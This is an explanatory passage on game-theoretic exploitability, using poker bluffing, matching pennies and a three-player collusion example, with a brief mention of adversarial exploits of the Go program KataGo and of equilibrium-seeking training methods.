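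A richer model of the opponent can also make a victim more exploitable, if the victim acts on it. In the bluffing example, where the opponent has a strong hand a third of the time and bets $100 into a pot of $100, suppose the player wins the pot whenever he has a weak hand and doesn't bet. Her average winnings per hand are:

| Her strategy when he bets | He never bluffs | He bluffs with a quarter of weak hands | He always bluffs |
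|---|---|---|---|
| Always fold | $67 | $50 | $0 |
| Call half the time | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Always call | $33 | $50 | $100 |

If she has learned that he never bluffs, she can earn an extra $17 per hand by always folding. But an opponent who knew she reasoned like this could avoid bluffing for a while, then bluff every time and leave her with nothing. She could limit the risk by adjusting only slightly. If she calls 40 per cent of the time, she earns about $53 when he never bluffs and $40 when he always does.

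### What equilibrium play guarantees

If the player calls half the time, which is her equilibrium strategy, she earns $50 however often her opponent bluffs. In any two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least her equilibrium payoff. Her opponent's equilibrium strategy is a best response to hers, so switching to another strategy can't earn him more and therefore can't leave her with less.

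In game theory, a strategy's exploitability is how much more a best-responding opponent can win against it than against an equilibrium strategy. An equilibrium strategy therefore has zero exploitability. Since Go is a two-player zero-sum game, KataGo could in principle have been unexploitable. Idealized versions of self-play do converge to an equilibrium, but KataGo's training evidently didn't. Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues both suggest methods that aim at equilibrium more directly. One such method has beaten professional poker players, and another has worked for Stratego, whose game tree is 10¹⁷⁵ times larger than Go's. None of the defences tested on KataGo used such methods.

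The guarantee also depends on playing the game that the strategy was computed for. A fair coin protects Alice in matching pennies, but if Bob can see how it lands before he chooses his own side, he wins every round. Seeing the coin changes the game, so his wins don't reveal a flaw in her strategy for matching pennies. An opponent who reads or alters the machinery an agent runs on also changes the game, and an equilibrium strategy protects against this only if the agent's model of the game includes it.

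With three or more players, the argument fails even if everyone knows the game exactly. An action that harms Alice need not benefit the player who takes it, because a third player may get the gain. Two opponents can also change their strategies together, and an equilibrium only rules out gains from one player changing alone.

Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol each choose heads or tails. If one of them differs from the other two, that player pays each of the others $1. If all three match, nobody pays. Tossing fair coins is an equilibrium in which each player breaks even on average. If Bob alone changes strategy, Alice still breaks even on average. But if Bob and Carol agree always to show the same side, Alice can never win. If she keeps tossing a fair coin, she is the odd one out half the time and pays $2, so she loses $1 a round on average. If Bob and Carol choose heads every time, she may notice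 and start playing heads too. But if they choose their shared side each round by tossing a coin she can't see, she loses $1 a round on average whatever she does.
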